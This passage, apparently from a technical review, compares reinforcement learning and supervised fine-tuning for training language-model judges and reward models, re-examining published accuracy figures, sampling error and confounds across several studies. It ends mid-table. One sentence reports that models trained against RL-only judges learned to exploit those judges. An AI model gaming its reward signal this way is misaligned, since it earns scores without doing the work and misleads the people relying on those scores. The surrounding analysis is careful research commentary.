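| Relation | Same winner as GPT-4, or a tie where GPT-4 has a tie | +2 |
| | Any other result | −1.5 |
| Absolute | Both scores equal to GPT-4's | +1 |
| | Right relation, and the two scores off by 2 or less in total | +0.6 |
| Confidence | Right relation, and a gap between the scores at least as wide as GPT-4's | +0.2 |

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to win back an ex-boyfriend. GPT-4 scored the two answers 8 and 4, and the 3B RL judge scored them 7 and 3. The judge's output would earn a reward of 3.8: 1 for format, 2 for picking the right winner, 0.6 for scores that differ from GPT-4's by 2 in total, and 0.2 for matching the gap between GPT-4's scores. Scores of 8 and 4 would earn the maximum of 4.2, scores of 6 and 3 would earn 3.0, and a tie at 5 would earn −0.5.

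This reward, unlike a right-or-wrong one, lets the judge learn even from a group of outputs that all reach the right verdict, because some come closer to GPT-4's scores than others.

### How large the gain is

The paper tests the judges on JudgeLM's 5,000 items, which GPT-4 labeled, and on PandaLM's, which people labeled. It reports F1 and agreement, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the label.

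| Test set and model | F1, SFT | F1, RL | Gain | Agreement, SFT | Agreement, RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 3B | 75.05 | 84.61 | 9.56 | 83.58 | 83.72 | 0.14 |
| JudgeLM, 7B | 83.06 | 84.73 | 1.67 | 82.00 | 83.74 | 1.74 |
| PandaLM, 3B | 66.10 | 72.12 | 6.02 | 70.57 | 77.68 | 7.11 |
| PandaLM, 7B | 67.98 | 75.05 | 7.07 | 73.57 | 78.28 | 4.71 |

Chen, Hu and colleagues report an average F1 improvement of 8.14% over SFT models of the same size. The four F1 gains in the table average 6.1 points, or 8.6% in relative terms, and neither matches the reported figure. The average gain in agreement is smaller, at 3.4 points.

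The largest F1 gain, 9.56 points for the 3B model on JudgeLM, comes with almost no change in agreement. This can happen because F1 is calculated separately for each of the three possible outcomes and then averaged, so ties get a third of the weight even if they make up a tenth of the items. F1 for ties is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the judge's tie verdicts that are right, and recall, the share of true ties that the judge finds.

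Suppose a test set has 450 wins for the first answer, 450 for the second and 100 ties. One judge never declares a tie and gets 405 of the 450 wins right for each answer. Another declares 100 ties, of which 60 are right, and gets 375 of the 450 wins right for each answer. Both agree with the labels on 81% of items, but their F1 scores, averaged over the three outcomes, are about 57 and 76. Something similar happened in one of the paper's experiments. With a small bonus for rationales longer than 120 tokens, the 7B judge's F1 on PandaLM fell from 75.05 to 71.34 while its agreement stayed at 78.28.

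The two F1 scores behind the 9.56-point gain may also have been calculated differently. For five of the six Qwen judges tested on JudgeLM, trained and untrained, the reported F1 equals the harmonic mean of the overall precision and recall printed beside it, but for the 3B SFT judge it does not. That judge is also the only one of the four trained judges whose precision and recall are both far below its agreement, at about 75 and 76 against 84. Averaging the scores over the three outcomes would produce this pattern. Agreement is the safer measure here, and RL and SFT are level on it.

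The 7B gain on JudgeLM, 1.74 points of agreement, is just above the threshold of about 1.5 points for two scores on separate samples of 5,000 items. But the 7B SFT judge looks like a weak baseline, because it scores below the 3B SFT judge, and the paper gives training settings only for the RL runs. The 7B RL judge reaches 83.74% agreement, while Zhu and colleagues had already reached 83.71% on the same test set with plain SFT on all 100,000 items, starting from Vicuna-7B, an older model. Chen, Hu and colleagues' table lists a different version of JudgeLM, with 81.11% agreement, which Zhu and colleagues trained to work both with and without a reference answer.

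RL has a clearer advantage on PandaLM, whose questions and human labels neither judge saw in training. The gains of 7.1 and 4.7 points of agreement both exceed this test set's threshold of about 3.8 points at these accuracies. But part of the 7B gain depends on the graded reward. Without the absolute and confidence terms, the reward depends only on format and on picking the right winner, which is close to the verdict-correctness rewards other groups use in RL. With this simpler reward, the 7B judge's agreement falls to 75.78 and its F1 to 70.36. Its lead over the SFT judge shrinks to 2.2 points of agreement, which could be sampling error, and 2.4 points of F1.

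Much of the gain from the graded terms seems to come from tied items. On a version of PandaLM without ties, removing those terms lowers agreement by only 1.1 points, from 83.56 to 82.44. The paper gives no SFT results for that version, so it is unclear how much of RL's lead over SFT also comes from ties.

### Scores first or reasoning first

Zhu and colleagues had their judge give the scores first and the explanation afterwards, mainly for speed. On eight GPUs, their 7B judge needs 3 minutes to score 5,000 pairs and 50 minutes if it also writes the explanations.

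The SFT judge in the JudgeLRM comparison appears to have learned to give scores before explaining them. In one example from the paper, the judges compare two answers to a request for study notes on the history of the United States. The first answer is a vague, repetitive paragraph, and the second is a list of 14 dated events, which all three human annotators preferred. The 7B SFT judge first gives both answers a 5, then explains in three sentences that both were relevant and accurate but "the response was repetitive". The 7B RL judge discusses each answer, identifies a wrong founding date in the first, and ends with scores of 2 and 9.

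The SFT judge gives its scores before its explanation, so any model answering in this format would struggle to use reasoning, however it was trained. Chen, Hu and colleagues nevertheless take the judge's thin explanation as a sign that it doesn't reason about the task. Their comparison changes the order of the output, the amount of reasoning and the training method at once.

Other experiments give very different estimates of the effect of order alone. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two 7B judges on 3,500 items, one to give scores first and the other to explain first. Agreement was 75.87% for the scores-first judge and 75.54% for the explanation-first judge, a difference well within sampling error, so reordering the text did not measurably improve accuracy. The explanation-first judge was less biased toward the first answer, however. The experiment was small, and GPT-4 had written the training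 explanations to justify scores it had already given. If Zhu and colleagues simply moved those explanations ahead of the scores, the judge learned to write justifications, which may be less useful than working through the problem.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed only whether the model reasons. They tested the same Qwen3 weights on RewardBench with and without a "thinking" stage, showing each pair of responses in both orders. Thinking raised the 4B model's average accuracy from 79.1% to 89.7%, using about 1.8 times the computation. It gained 19 points on both the hard chat and reasoning categories, but only 1 point on ordinary chat and 3.5 on safety. The two smaller models' average accuracy also rose by about 10 points.

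The model wasn't trained as a judge between the two modes, so this gap can't come from RL on preference pairs. The gap may still overstate how much reasoning would help an ordinary SFT judge, because Qwen3's earlier training had already taught it to reason at length, and Qwen2.5-Instruct had no comparable thinking mode.

The two estimates of the gain from reasoning first are roughly zero and 10 points, and every gain in agreement in the JudgeLRM table falls between them. Reasoning first could therefore account for all of RL's lead or none of it. Researchers could narrow this range by training a third judge, the same Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on the same 100,000 items with a good rationale placed before the scores.

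### Does RL help most where judging needs reasoning?

Chen, Hu and colleagues also argue that RL helps most on items that demand reasoning. They had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 10, how much reasoning each PandaLM item takes to judge, and counted items rated 5 or higher as requiring reasoning. They then sorted items into five domains by the application each prompt was written for, such as Netflix, Excel or Gmail, and compared the 7B judges' F1 scores in each domain.

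| Domain | Items | Requiring reasoning | F1, base model | F1, SFT | F1, RL | RL minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and productivity | 105 | 6.7% | 59.71 | 74.88 | 74.86 | −0.02 |
| Social and professional networking | 104 | 11.5% | 50.08 | 58.43 | 60.15 | 1.72 |
| Search and information | 108 | 18.5% | 44.06 | 58.11 | 60.41 | 2.30 |
| Everyday life | 190 | 24.2% | 57.15 | 60.75 | 65.01 | 4.26 |
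| Entertainment and media | 195 | 28.7% | 56.95 | 62.52 | 67.01 | 4.49 |

RL's lead over SFT grows by about 0.2 points for each percentage-point increase in a domain's share of reasoning items, and a straight line explains 95% of the variation between domains. This is weaker evidence than the 95% suggests, because the line is fitted to only five noisy estimates, one per domain. If exactly one of the two judges were right on 20% of the items, the standard error of the accuracy difference would be 3 to 4 points per domain. Even the largest domain would then need a gap of about 6 points for statistical significance, and the biggest gap in any domain is 4.5. All five estimates also lie within half a point of the line, much closer than would normally be expected with samples of this size, so some of the fit is probably luck.

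The result also depends on the baseline. The paper's text describes the trend as a comparison between the RL judge and the untrained base model, but the numbers come from comparing the RL judge with the SFT judge. Measured against the base model, RL's gain falls by about 0.2 points for each additional percentage point of reasoning items in a domain, while SFT's gain falls by 0.4 points. RL's lead over SFT therefore widens in domains with more reasoning because SFT's gain shrinks faster.

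The reasoning ratings are another weak point. They matched human labels well on a sample of 100 items, with a kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement), but GPT-4 made a mistake in one of the paper's two examples. The prompt asks for a solution to *x*³ − 4*x*² + 6*x* − 24 = 0, and the two answers are *x* = 2 and *x* = 0. GPT-4 rated the item 3 out of 10 and explained that recognizing *x* = 2 as correct takes little reasoning. Substituting 2 gives −20 and substituting 0 gives −24, so both answers are wrong, and the three annotators had marked a tie. GPT-4 gave the low rating partly because it treated a wrong answer as correct.

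The percentages imply that GPT-4 rated 141 of the 702 items as requiring reasoning. A more direct test would compare the judges on those 141 items and on the other 561, regardless of domain. Even a clear result would not show whether the gain came from reasoning first or from reinforcement learning, because a judge that reasons before scoring should do better on items that require reasoning, whatever its training method. For example, thinking helped the Qwen3 models most in the hard chat and reasoning categories.

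### RM-R1: adding rationales and RL in separate steps

Chen, Li and colleagues come closer to separating the two factors. They trained five judges from the same Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct model, only some of which reason before the verdict. The full dataset has about 72,000 preference pairs, and a smaller one contains only the pairs with teacher-written rationales, about 9,000 in total.

| Training | Pairs | Reasons first | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
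|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only SFT | 9,000 | No | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Distillation | 9,000 | Yes | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Answer-only SFT | 72,000 | No | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Distillation, then answer-only SFT | 72,000 | No | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Distillation, then RL | 72,000 | Yes | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

The judges in the first two rows are both trained by SFT on the same pairs, but only the second, the distilled judge, has rationales in its target text. Its published average is 2.6 points higher, but the three scores in the top row actually average 76.8, so the gain is closer to 2.3. None of that gain comes from RL, but it combines the effect of reasoning before the verdict with the effect of learning from text written by two stronger models.

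Adding RL to the distilled judge raises the average by another 2.0 points, from 79.2 to 81.2. This step also adds 64,000 more labelled pairs, so not all of the gain can be attributed to RL.

The comparison that uses the full data on both sides shows a larger gap. Starting from the same distilled judge, RL leads to 81.2 and answer-only SFT to 77.8, a difference of 3.4 points. The paper presents comparisons like this one, on equal amounts of data, as evidence for reasoning-based training. The gap is very uneven across benchmarks:

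| Benchmark | Distilled judge | After answer-only SFT | After RL | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.0 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 0.2 |
| RM-Bench | 76.3 | 76.7 | 79.1 | 2.4 |
| RMB | 72.0 | 65.4 | 73.0 | 7.6 |

RMB accounts for three quarters of the total gap. Without it, the average gap would be 1.3 points. Most of the RMB gap arises because answer-only SFT lowers the distilled judge's score by 6.6 points, while RL raises it by only 1.0.

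Across all five judges, RMB scores depend almost entirely on whether the judge reasons before answering. The two that do score 72.0 and 73.0. The three that answer immediately score between 65.4 and 66.9, whether they trained on 9,000 pairs or 72,000 and whether or not they had learned from rationales earlier.

RMB's scoring may enlarge the difference. The overall score gives equal weight to pairwise comparisons and to best-of-N items, where the judge must pick the best of several answers. One wrong comparison can make the judge fail a best-of-N item, so a modest gap on pairs can widen there. The training data may matter too, because about 66% of the pairs come from sources the paper classes as reasoning, mainly mathematics and code, while RMB covers a wide range of everyday requests. The ablation doesn't break down the RMB scores enough to check either explanation.

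On RewardBench, the number of training pairs matters most. Both judges trained on 9,000 pairs score about 89, and all three trained on the full data score about 91. The best of the three reasons before answering and was trained with RL, but it leads the judge trained with answer-only SFT by half a point, which is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

The best evidence that RL itself helps comes from RM-Bench. Increasing the training data from 9,000 to 72,000 pairs adds only 0.6 points under answer-only SFT, while the step from distillation to RL adds 2.8. The 2.8-point gain may or may not be statistically significant, because the threshold for separate samples ranges from about 1 point to about 3, depending on how strongly errors cluster within prompts.

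Under answer-only SFT, the additional pairs raise the three-benchmark average by about 0.6 points, which allows a rough correction for the extra data. If the pairs helped a judge that reasons by the same amount, RL would account for about 1.5 of the 2.0 points it appears to add. That assumption could easily be wrong, because a judge might learn far more from a rationale on each new pair than from a bare label, in which case RL's share would be smaller.

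### The missing judge

The experiment lacks a judge trained by rationale SFT on the full data. That judge would reason first, as the RL judge does, and would see the same 72,000 pairs, so comparing the two would show what RL adds beyond reasoning and more data. Training it would require rationales for the other 64,000 pairs, either from the teacher models or by rejection sampling from the distilled judge. Teacher rationales would also bring in outside knowledge that the RL stage doesn't have, so the comparison would measure something slightly different depending on the source.

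*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) includes such a comparison for abductive reasoning, a different task in which a model looks for the most plausible explanation of some observations. The researchers generated rationales for the RL training pool, in the format the RL model used, and fine-tuned the same base model on them. RL with a reward for correct answers beat this SFT on every held-out task with Qwen3-4B, and on 9 of 11 tasks with another base model. Both models reasoned first, so that can't explain the gains. The quality of the synthetic rationales still could explain them, and the results may be different for judging.

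In another experiment, Chen, Li and colleagues kept the RL method the same and varied how much the judge could reason. They trained versions of a 14B judge with GRPO on identical data and hyperparameters, with token limits ranging from 512 to 8,192 in both training and testing. Average performance across the three benchmarks rose with the token limit. DeepSeek had already trained the base model to write long chains of reasoning, so the shortest limits may have cut the judge off before it reached a verdict. Still, the result shows that an RL judge's accuracy depends heavily on how many tokens it can use to reason.

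### How far RL gets without rationales to imitate

RM-R1's ablation also includes RL-only judges. On RewardBench, the untrained 32B model scores 85.8. RL raises the score to 89.5 with a plain prompt and 90.8 with the most detailed prompt. Distillation followed by RL with that same detailed prompt reaches 91.4.

Chen, Li and colleagues conclude from these numbers that "RL training alone is insufficient" and write that it only slightly improves performance on hard chat and reasoning tasks. But the plain-prompt version gains 7.2 points on hard chat and 8.1 on reasoning. With the better prompt, RL alone achieves 5.0 points of the full method's 5.6-point improvement. The remaining 0.6 points is well below the roughly 1.5 points needed for a significant difference at this level of accuracy.

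The scores by category make the case for distillation weaker still:

| Category | Pairs | Untrained | RL only, better prompt | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 95.8 | 92.3 | 95.3 |
| Hard chat | 456 | 74.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Safety | 740 | 86.8 | 91.6 | 91.9 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 86.3 | 96.3 | 95.2 |

The lead from distillation comes almost entirely from ordinary chat, where a difference of 3 points is about 11 pairs. The RL-only judge is ahead on reasoning, the largest category. RewardBench's average gives the four categories equal weight, but weighting them by number of pairs would put both judges at about 92.6%.

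Distillation may still be useful for other reasons. RL alone lowered the score on ordinary chat by 3.5 points, and starting from the distilled judge avoided nearly all of that loss. In a 14B run without distillation, the reward dropped sharply near the end of training, while the run that began from a distilled judge improved steadily. Smaller models may need distillation more. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that weak models often fail to discover good grading criteria through RL, but they ran this ablation only at 32B. Liu, Yu and colleagues, who trained models of 1.7B to 14B, found access to the labelling model's reasoning essential.

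On their project page, Chen, Li and colleagues make the narrower claim that RL recipes copied directly from mathematics are not enough to train a strong judge. The ablation fits this narrower claim better, since changing the prompt alone added 1.3 points.

RewardBench is also a poor test of either claim. Answer-only SFT on the full data scores 90.9 there, matching the best RL-only judge, even though it writes no reasoning. Reasoning made a much larger difference on RMB, and RL made a much larger difference on RM-Bench, but the ablation includes no RL-only results for either benchmark.

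## Adding reinforcement learning to a judge already trained on rationales, or skipping the supervised stage

In RM-R1's ablation, adding RL to a distilled judge raised its average score by 2.0 points, but the RL stage also added 64,000 labelled pairs. Other groups have compared judges before and after RL with smaller changes in the data, and two of them also trained RL-only judges. Their estimates of the gain from RL range from zero to about 10 points.

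### Distilling the labeller's reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, trained judges to agree with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They took prompts and answers from an existing preference dataset and had gpt-oss-120b reason about each answer and score it from 0 to 9. This gave them about 164,000 training examples, each with a score and the reasoning behind it. Qwen3 judges with up to 8 billion parameters first learned by SFT to reproduce both. GRPO then rewarded them for scores close to gpt-oss-120b's:

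> reward = 1 − (*ŝ* − *s*)²/81, or −1 if the output contains no valid score

Here *s* is gpt-oss-120b's score and *ŝ* is the judge's. An error of one point earns 0.99, an error of two earns 0.95, and an error of nine, the largest possible, earns 0.

The group found that the RL stage helped mainly by reducing malformed outputs, which fell from 5–10% after SFT to under 1%.

The reward function helps explain why. Suppose the judge writes eight outputs about one answer. Four give exactly the right score, three are off by two, and one gives no score. The GRPO advantages are +0.41 for each exact score, +0.33 for each score off by two, and −2.64 for the output with no score. The update strongly reduces the probability of the output with no score and raises the probability of the other seven almost equally. If all eight outputs are valid, with four exact and four off by two, the advantages are +1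 and −1, and the whole update favors more accurate scoring.

If 7% of outputs are malformed and the failures are spread evenly over the inputs, 44% of groups of eight contain at least one malformed output, compared with 8% of groups when 1% are malformed. Early in RL, much of the training signal therefore comes from whether the judge finishes its output properly.

### How much formatting alone can be worth

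The paper doesn't report a separate score for the judge after SFT, so the size of the gain from RL is unknown. As in the earlier example, better formatting alone could raise the score by several points. If malformed outputs count as wrong, a judge that is right in 85% of its well-formed outputs scores about 79% when 7% of its outputs are malformed and about 84% when 1% are.

A side experiment in the same study shows why this matters for comparisons. The group trained two Qwen3-8B judges to pick the better of two answers, one by answer-only SFT and the other by distillation followed by RL. The labels again came from gpt-oss-120b.

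| Qwen3-8B judge | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| Trained | 90.0% | 94.8% |

If 1% of the trained reasoning judge's outputs are malformed, it is right in 95.8% of the rest. With the same accuracy on well-formed outputs, it would score between 86% and 91% if 5 to 10% of its outputs were malformed. The judge that answers immediately scores 90.0%, so the reasoning judge may have had no lead before RL fixed its formatting. This assumes that the pairwise judges produced malformed outputs as often as the other judges did.

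In the table, the reasoning judge leads the non-reasoning judge by 4.8 points after training, but reasoning first already gave the untrained model a 5.2-point gain. Distillation and RL kept the lead about the same in points but widened it as a share of errors, since reasoning first removed about a quarter of the untrained model's errors and about half of the trained model's.

### What reinforcement learning achieves without the teacher's reasoning

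Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained judges by GRPO alone. These RL-only judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's scores but never saw its reasoning.

| Base model | Distillation, then RL | RL only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.94 | 85.10 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.34 | 85.99 | 3.35 |

The figures are Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100. Alpha compares the average squared difference between the judge's scores and gpt-oss-120b's with the average expected if scores were paired at random. It is 1 minus the ratio of the two, so a figure of 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 8B judge's disagreement is 10.7% of the chance level with distillation and 14.0% without it, so distillation removes about a quarter of it. For the 4B judge, distillation removes about a twentieth.

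The test set has 738 answers. If alpha has roughly the same standard error as a correlation coefficient, two judges tested on separate samples of that size would have to differ by about 2.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The difference is that large for the 8B judges but not for the 4B judges. The RL-only 8B score is also somewhat doubtful, because the paper elsewhere reports the same number, 85.99, for a different 8B judge. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

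Even a score from 0 to 9 leaves out most of what a teacher's rationale contains. Under the scoring instructions, an answer must comply precisely with the user's request, without adding anything the user didn't ask for, and then be helpful, accurate, suitably detailed and harmless. The rationale shows which of these requirements an answer failed, but a score of 4 doesn't. A judge trained only with RL therefore has to infer gpt-oss-120b's standard from many scores.

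With enough labels, a judge can learn much of what written grading criteria would provide. In another experiment, gpt-oss-120b wrote grading criteria for each prompt without seeing the answer, and the group gave them to a 14B judge that scores answers without reasoning. The criteria raised the untrained judge's alpha from 41.7 to 60.9. After answer-only SFT on the scores, the judge reached 87.8 without the criteria and 89.7 with them, a difference small enough to be sampling error.

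The quality of the rationales matters too. The group had gpt-oss-120b generate rationales at three levels of reasoning effort, trained an 8B judge on each set, and then applied RL. They kept only examples where the lower-effort score matched the high-effort score.

| Teacher's effort | Training examples | Judge's average reasoning length | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 125,000 | 43 tokens | 79.88 |
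| Medium | 165,000 | 200 tokens | 85.99 |
| High | 164,000 | 982 tokens | 89.34 |

The judge distilled from low-effort rationales finished about five points below the RL-only 4B judge, which is half its size. Some of that gap may come from the distilled judge's smaller training set. But Qwen3 can already reason at length, and SFT on very short rationales probably suppressed that ability, which RL did not restore. A supervised stage with poor rationales can therefore leave a judge worse off than skipping the stage.

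Liu, Yu and colleagues call the teacher's reasoning essential, mainly because in a further test, models trained against the RL-only judges ended up exploiting those judges. A difference of 0.8 or 3.4 points alone would not support so strong a conclusion.

### The same preference pairs in both stages

Hong and colleagues report scores before and after RL, and their RL stage appears to add no new labels. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of about 10,000 human-labeled pairs. They generated ten rationales per pair with the reasoning model QwQ-32B, then filtered by the human label. This left about 6,000 pairs for a binary judge, which picks A or B, and about 4,000 for a graded judge, which also rates the strength of the preference.

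SFT made five passes over the longest correct rationales. GRPO then made one pass for the binary judge and two for the graded one. The table shows accuracy on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, on the harder and more varied HelpSteer3-Preference, and on two of the benchmarks introduced earlier.

| Test set | Binary, SFT | Binary, SFT then RL | Gain | Graded, SFT | Graded, SFT then RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
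| HelpSteer2 | 74.86 | 81.53 | 6.67 | 74.86 | 76.70 | 1.84 |
| HelpSteer3 | 71.48 | 73.28 | 1.80 | 67.92 | 71.41 | 3.49 |
| RewardBench | 85.44 | 86.35 | 0.91 | 83.17 | 84.49 | 1.32 |
| RM-Bench | 75.19 | 75.06 | −0.13 | 71.95 | 72.37 | 0.42 |

All four differences between the judges with RL and the SFT judges are below the thresholds for separate samples, which are about 1.8 points on RewardBench and 1.1 on RM-Bench at these accuracies. The results therefore don't support Hong and colleagues' claim that the judges with RL substantially outperform the SFT judges on these benchmarks.

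The 6.67-point gain on HelpSteer2 is the largest in the table, but the test set is small. The published percentages are consistent with 352 pairs, which gives a threshold of about 6.1 points. For HelpSteer3, they are consistent with 1,920 pairs, which gives a threshold of about 2.9 points. Only two of the eight changes exceed the threshold, one for the binary judge on HelpSteer2 and one for the graded judge on HelpSteer3. Seven of the eight are positive, so RL probably helps a little, most of all on data similar to the training pairs.

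More supervised training would probably not have closed the gap, because the group tried up to ten passes of SFT and settled on five. But they don't report how many outputs were malformed at each stage, so some of the gain could come from better formatting.

The choice of rationales had a larger effect than RL on the two benchmarks furthest from the training data. Hong and colleagues also trained binary judges by SFT on two kinds of shorter rationale for the same pairs: short explanations that QwQ-32B wrote after its long private reasoning, and people's explanations of their own choices, which came with the dataset.

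| Binary judge | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on QwQ-32B's short explanations | 76.14 | 72.01 | 78.26 | 67.51 |
| SFT on human explanations | 80.97 | 72.03 | 80.79 | 67.79 |
| SFT on QwQ-32B's long reasoning | 74.86 | 71.48 | 85.44 | 75.19 |
| The same, then RL | 81.53 | 73.28 | 86.35 | 75.06 |

Switching from short explanations to long reasoning raises accuracy by 7.2 points on RewardBench and 7.7 on RM-Bench, without any RL. It does not raise accuracy on HelpSteer2, where the judge needs RL to improve. Even there, RL only brings the judge to the same accuracy as SFT on human explanations, which are about 100 tokens long. Like gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, these explanations accompany the labels the judge has to predict, so they can show what the labellers valued. RL on the labels may teach the judge some of the same preferences indirectly.

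A clearer benefit of RL was shorter outputs. The binary judge's outputs shrank by 24% on HelpSteer2 and 44% on RM-Bench, where the average fell from 3,229 tokens to 1,799 with no real change in accuracy. The reward has no term for length, but the group capped outputs at 4,096 tokens during RL, and an output that reaches the cap before its verdict receives no reward. This alone would favour shorter reasoning.

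### Adding reinforcement learning after rejection sampling

DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for each prompt, critiques the answers against them and gives each answer a score. Its developers began with rejective fine-tuning, a form of rejection sampling, rather than SFT on a fixed teacher's best rationales, and then applied online RL. In their RM-R1 paper, Chen, Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek-GRM scores 84.5 on RewardBench and 67.0 on RMB without RL, and 86.0 and 69.0 with it.

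The 1.5-point gain on RewardBench falls just short of the 1.8-point threshold at this accuracy. The 2.0-point gain on RMB is about twice the threshold for independent pairs, but the true threshold is higher because RMB's pairs share prompts and its overall score includes best-of-N items. Both gains are close to the 2.0-point average that RL added to RM-R1's distilled judge. They show the benefit of continuing to train with RL, but not whether the same amount of additional rejection sampling would have done as well.

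### A safety classifier tested in both output orders

A study of safety classification, a narrower task, offers a closer match on data and tests whether RL improves the verdict itself or the reasoning before it. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) describes a model from Alibaba that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or as one of 28 kinds of risk, such as drug crimes or malicious code, and explains its choice. Unlike most judges in this literature, it doesn't compare two answers, but like them it produces a label that a program can check and an explanation that a program can't.

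The group trained one version by SFT on 2 million examples and another by SFT followed by GRPO on the same dataset. The reward was 0.5 for correctly calling the text safe or unsafe and another 0.5 for the right category, with a penalty of 0.2 for badly formatted output. They tested both versions in two modes, one where the model gives the category before explaining it and one where it explains first. The table averages the published F1 scores over eight groups of benchmarks, which cover prompts and answers in general safety, multilingual, attack and safe-completion tests.

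| Training | Category first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| Gain from GRPO | 0.4 | 2.2 |

When the model wrote its explanation before the category, GRPO improved the score on all eight groups, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. When it wrote the category first, the changes ranged from −0.3 to +1.2 points. This fits the earlier prediction from the two-word summaries that RL should help a model little if it outputs only a short verdict, and more if it writes at length first.

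After SFT alone, the model did worse when it explained its reasoning first than when it decided at once, by an average of 1.4 points. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that the explanations it had learned to write did not reliably support its decisions and could even distract from them. After GRPO, explaining first was slightly better.

A simpler explanation for part of this is the order of the SFT examples. They put the category before the explanation, so the SFT model learned to justify a category it had already given, and its training did not emphasize explaining first. If GRPO sampled outputs with the explanation first, as its stated aim of finding better reasoning suggests, it gave the model practice in that order. SFT on explanation-first examples might have done the same, but the group didn't train such a model.

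With the better order for each version, SFT scores 79.3 and GRPO scores 80.2, a gain of 0.9 points. Lin and colleagues decided the gain wasn't worth the delay of writing an explanation before every decision, so they released a model trained by SFT alone, which gives its category in the first token.

### Large gains on judging writing style

The largest reported gains come from another narrow task. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), who are not the RM-R1 group, trained judges to recognize an author's style. The judge reads a sample of someone's writing and two other texts, reasons about them, and scores the two texts on how closely they match the sample. The group built about 17,200 training pairs from the work of 63 authors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the rationales, and they kept those that gave the matching text the higher score.

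The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways: by SFT, by RL, and by SFT followed by RL. The RL reward was 1 for scoring the matching text higher, 0 for not doing so, and −1 for a malformed output. Two of the three test sets, with 334 pairs in total, contain news articles and mixed writing by authors absent from training. The third has 439 pairs from genres absent from training, such as blogs and chat logs.

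| Training | News | Mixed writing | New genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| RL only | 83.7 | 84.2 | 80.2 |
| SFT only | 86.1 | 87.7 | 82.2 |
| SFT, then RL | 93.8 | 94.6 | 92.3 |

Adding RL to the SFT judge raised accuracy by 7.7, 6.9 and 10.1 points. The 10.1-point gain, on new genres, is more than twice the threshold of about 4.4 points. The two stages also seem to contribute separately, since on new genres SFT alone adds 9.8 points to the untrained model, RL alone adds 7.8, and the two together add 19.9.

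The sampling thresholds are too optimistic here because the pairs come from very few writers. The news set covers three authors, the mixed set two, and the new-genre set three. A judge that happens to recognize one of these authors can gain on a large share of a test set at once. More authors would make the results more reliable, even with the same number of pairs.

The group's pairs also allowed shortcuts. Some matching texts were copies of the author's writing with five or six words replaced by synonyms, and others were different pieces by the same author. Many of the non-matching texts were written by language models, either imitating the author or in a random style. A judge could get many pairs right by spotting machine-written prose or wording that overlaps with the sample. RL would reinforce these shortcuts, and they would also raise the test score if the test pairs were built in the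 same way.

The SFT baseline may also have been weak. It was trained for only one pass over the data, or about 270 updates, while Hong and colleagues found five passes best for their long rationales and Liu, Yu and colleagues needed two or three. Some of the apparent gain from RL could come from further training of any kind.

### When the supervised stage matters

Li and colleagues found a much larger benefit from the supervised stage than other groups did. Their judge scored 10.1 to 12.1 points higher with SFT and RL than with RL alone. Distillation added 0.8 and 3.4 points of alpha to the Qwen3 judges, and only 0.6 points of RewardBench accuracy to RM-R1's 32B judge.

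Differences between the starting models probably explain part of this. Unlike Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3 could already reason at length, so an RL-only Qwen3 judge has useful rationales to reinforce from the start. In Li and colleagues' training curves, the judge that began with SFT wrote longer outputs and earned higher rewards throughout RL than the RL-only judge. Distillation helped the 8B Qwen3 judge more than the 4B one, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

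The RL settings may also have limited the performance of the RL-only style judge. Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, about a third of the rate in Liu, Yu and colleagues' study and a seventh of that in Hong and colleagues'. They also penalized the judge for drifting from its starting point, which Liu, Yu and colleagues did not. Small updates hinder a judge that starts near a good solution less than one that has to learn the task from the beginning. A longer run or a higher learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

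The RL-only judge also did 2.0 to 3.5 points worse than the SFT-only judge on all three style tests. This is one of the few direct comparisons between training on rationales and training on rewards with the same base model and preference pairs. The differences are within sampling error, and a teacher ten times the judge's size wrote the rationales. Still, RL outperformed SFT alone in this study only when it followed SFT.

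### The gains side by side

These studies report the judge's accuracy before and after RL but not its rate of malformed outputs, except for Liu, Yu and colleagues, who report only the rate. Every row below on the effect of adding RL could therefore include some gain from better formatting. RL also used additional compute in each of those rows.

| Judge | Stage added | Gain in points | Held equal | Other differences |
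|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 judges of gpt-oss-120b's scores | RL after distillation | Not reported; malformed outputs fell from 5–10% to under 1% | Base model, source of labels | Formatting, by the group's own account |
| Binary HelpSteer2 judge | RL after distillation | HelpSteer2 6.7, HelpSteer3 1.8, RewardBench 0.9, RM-Bench −0.1 | Base model, prompt, apparently the pairs | Output length |
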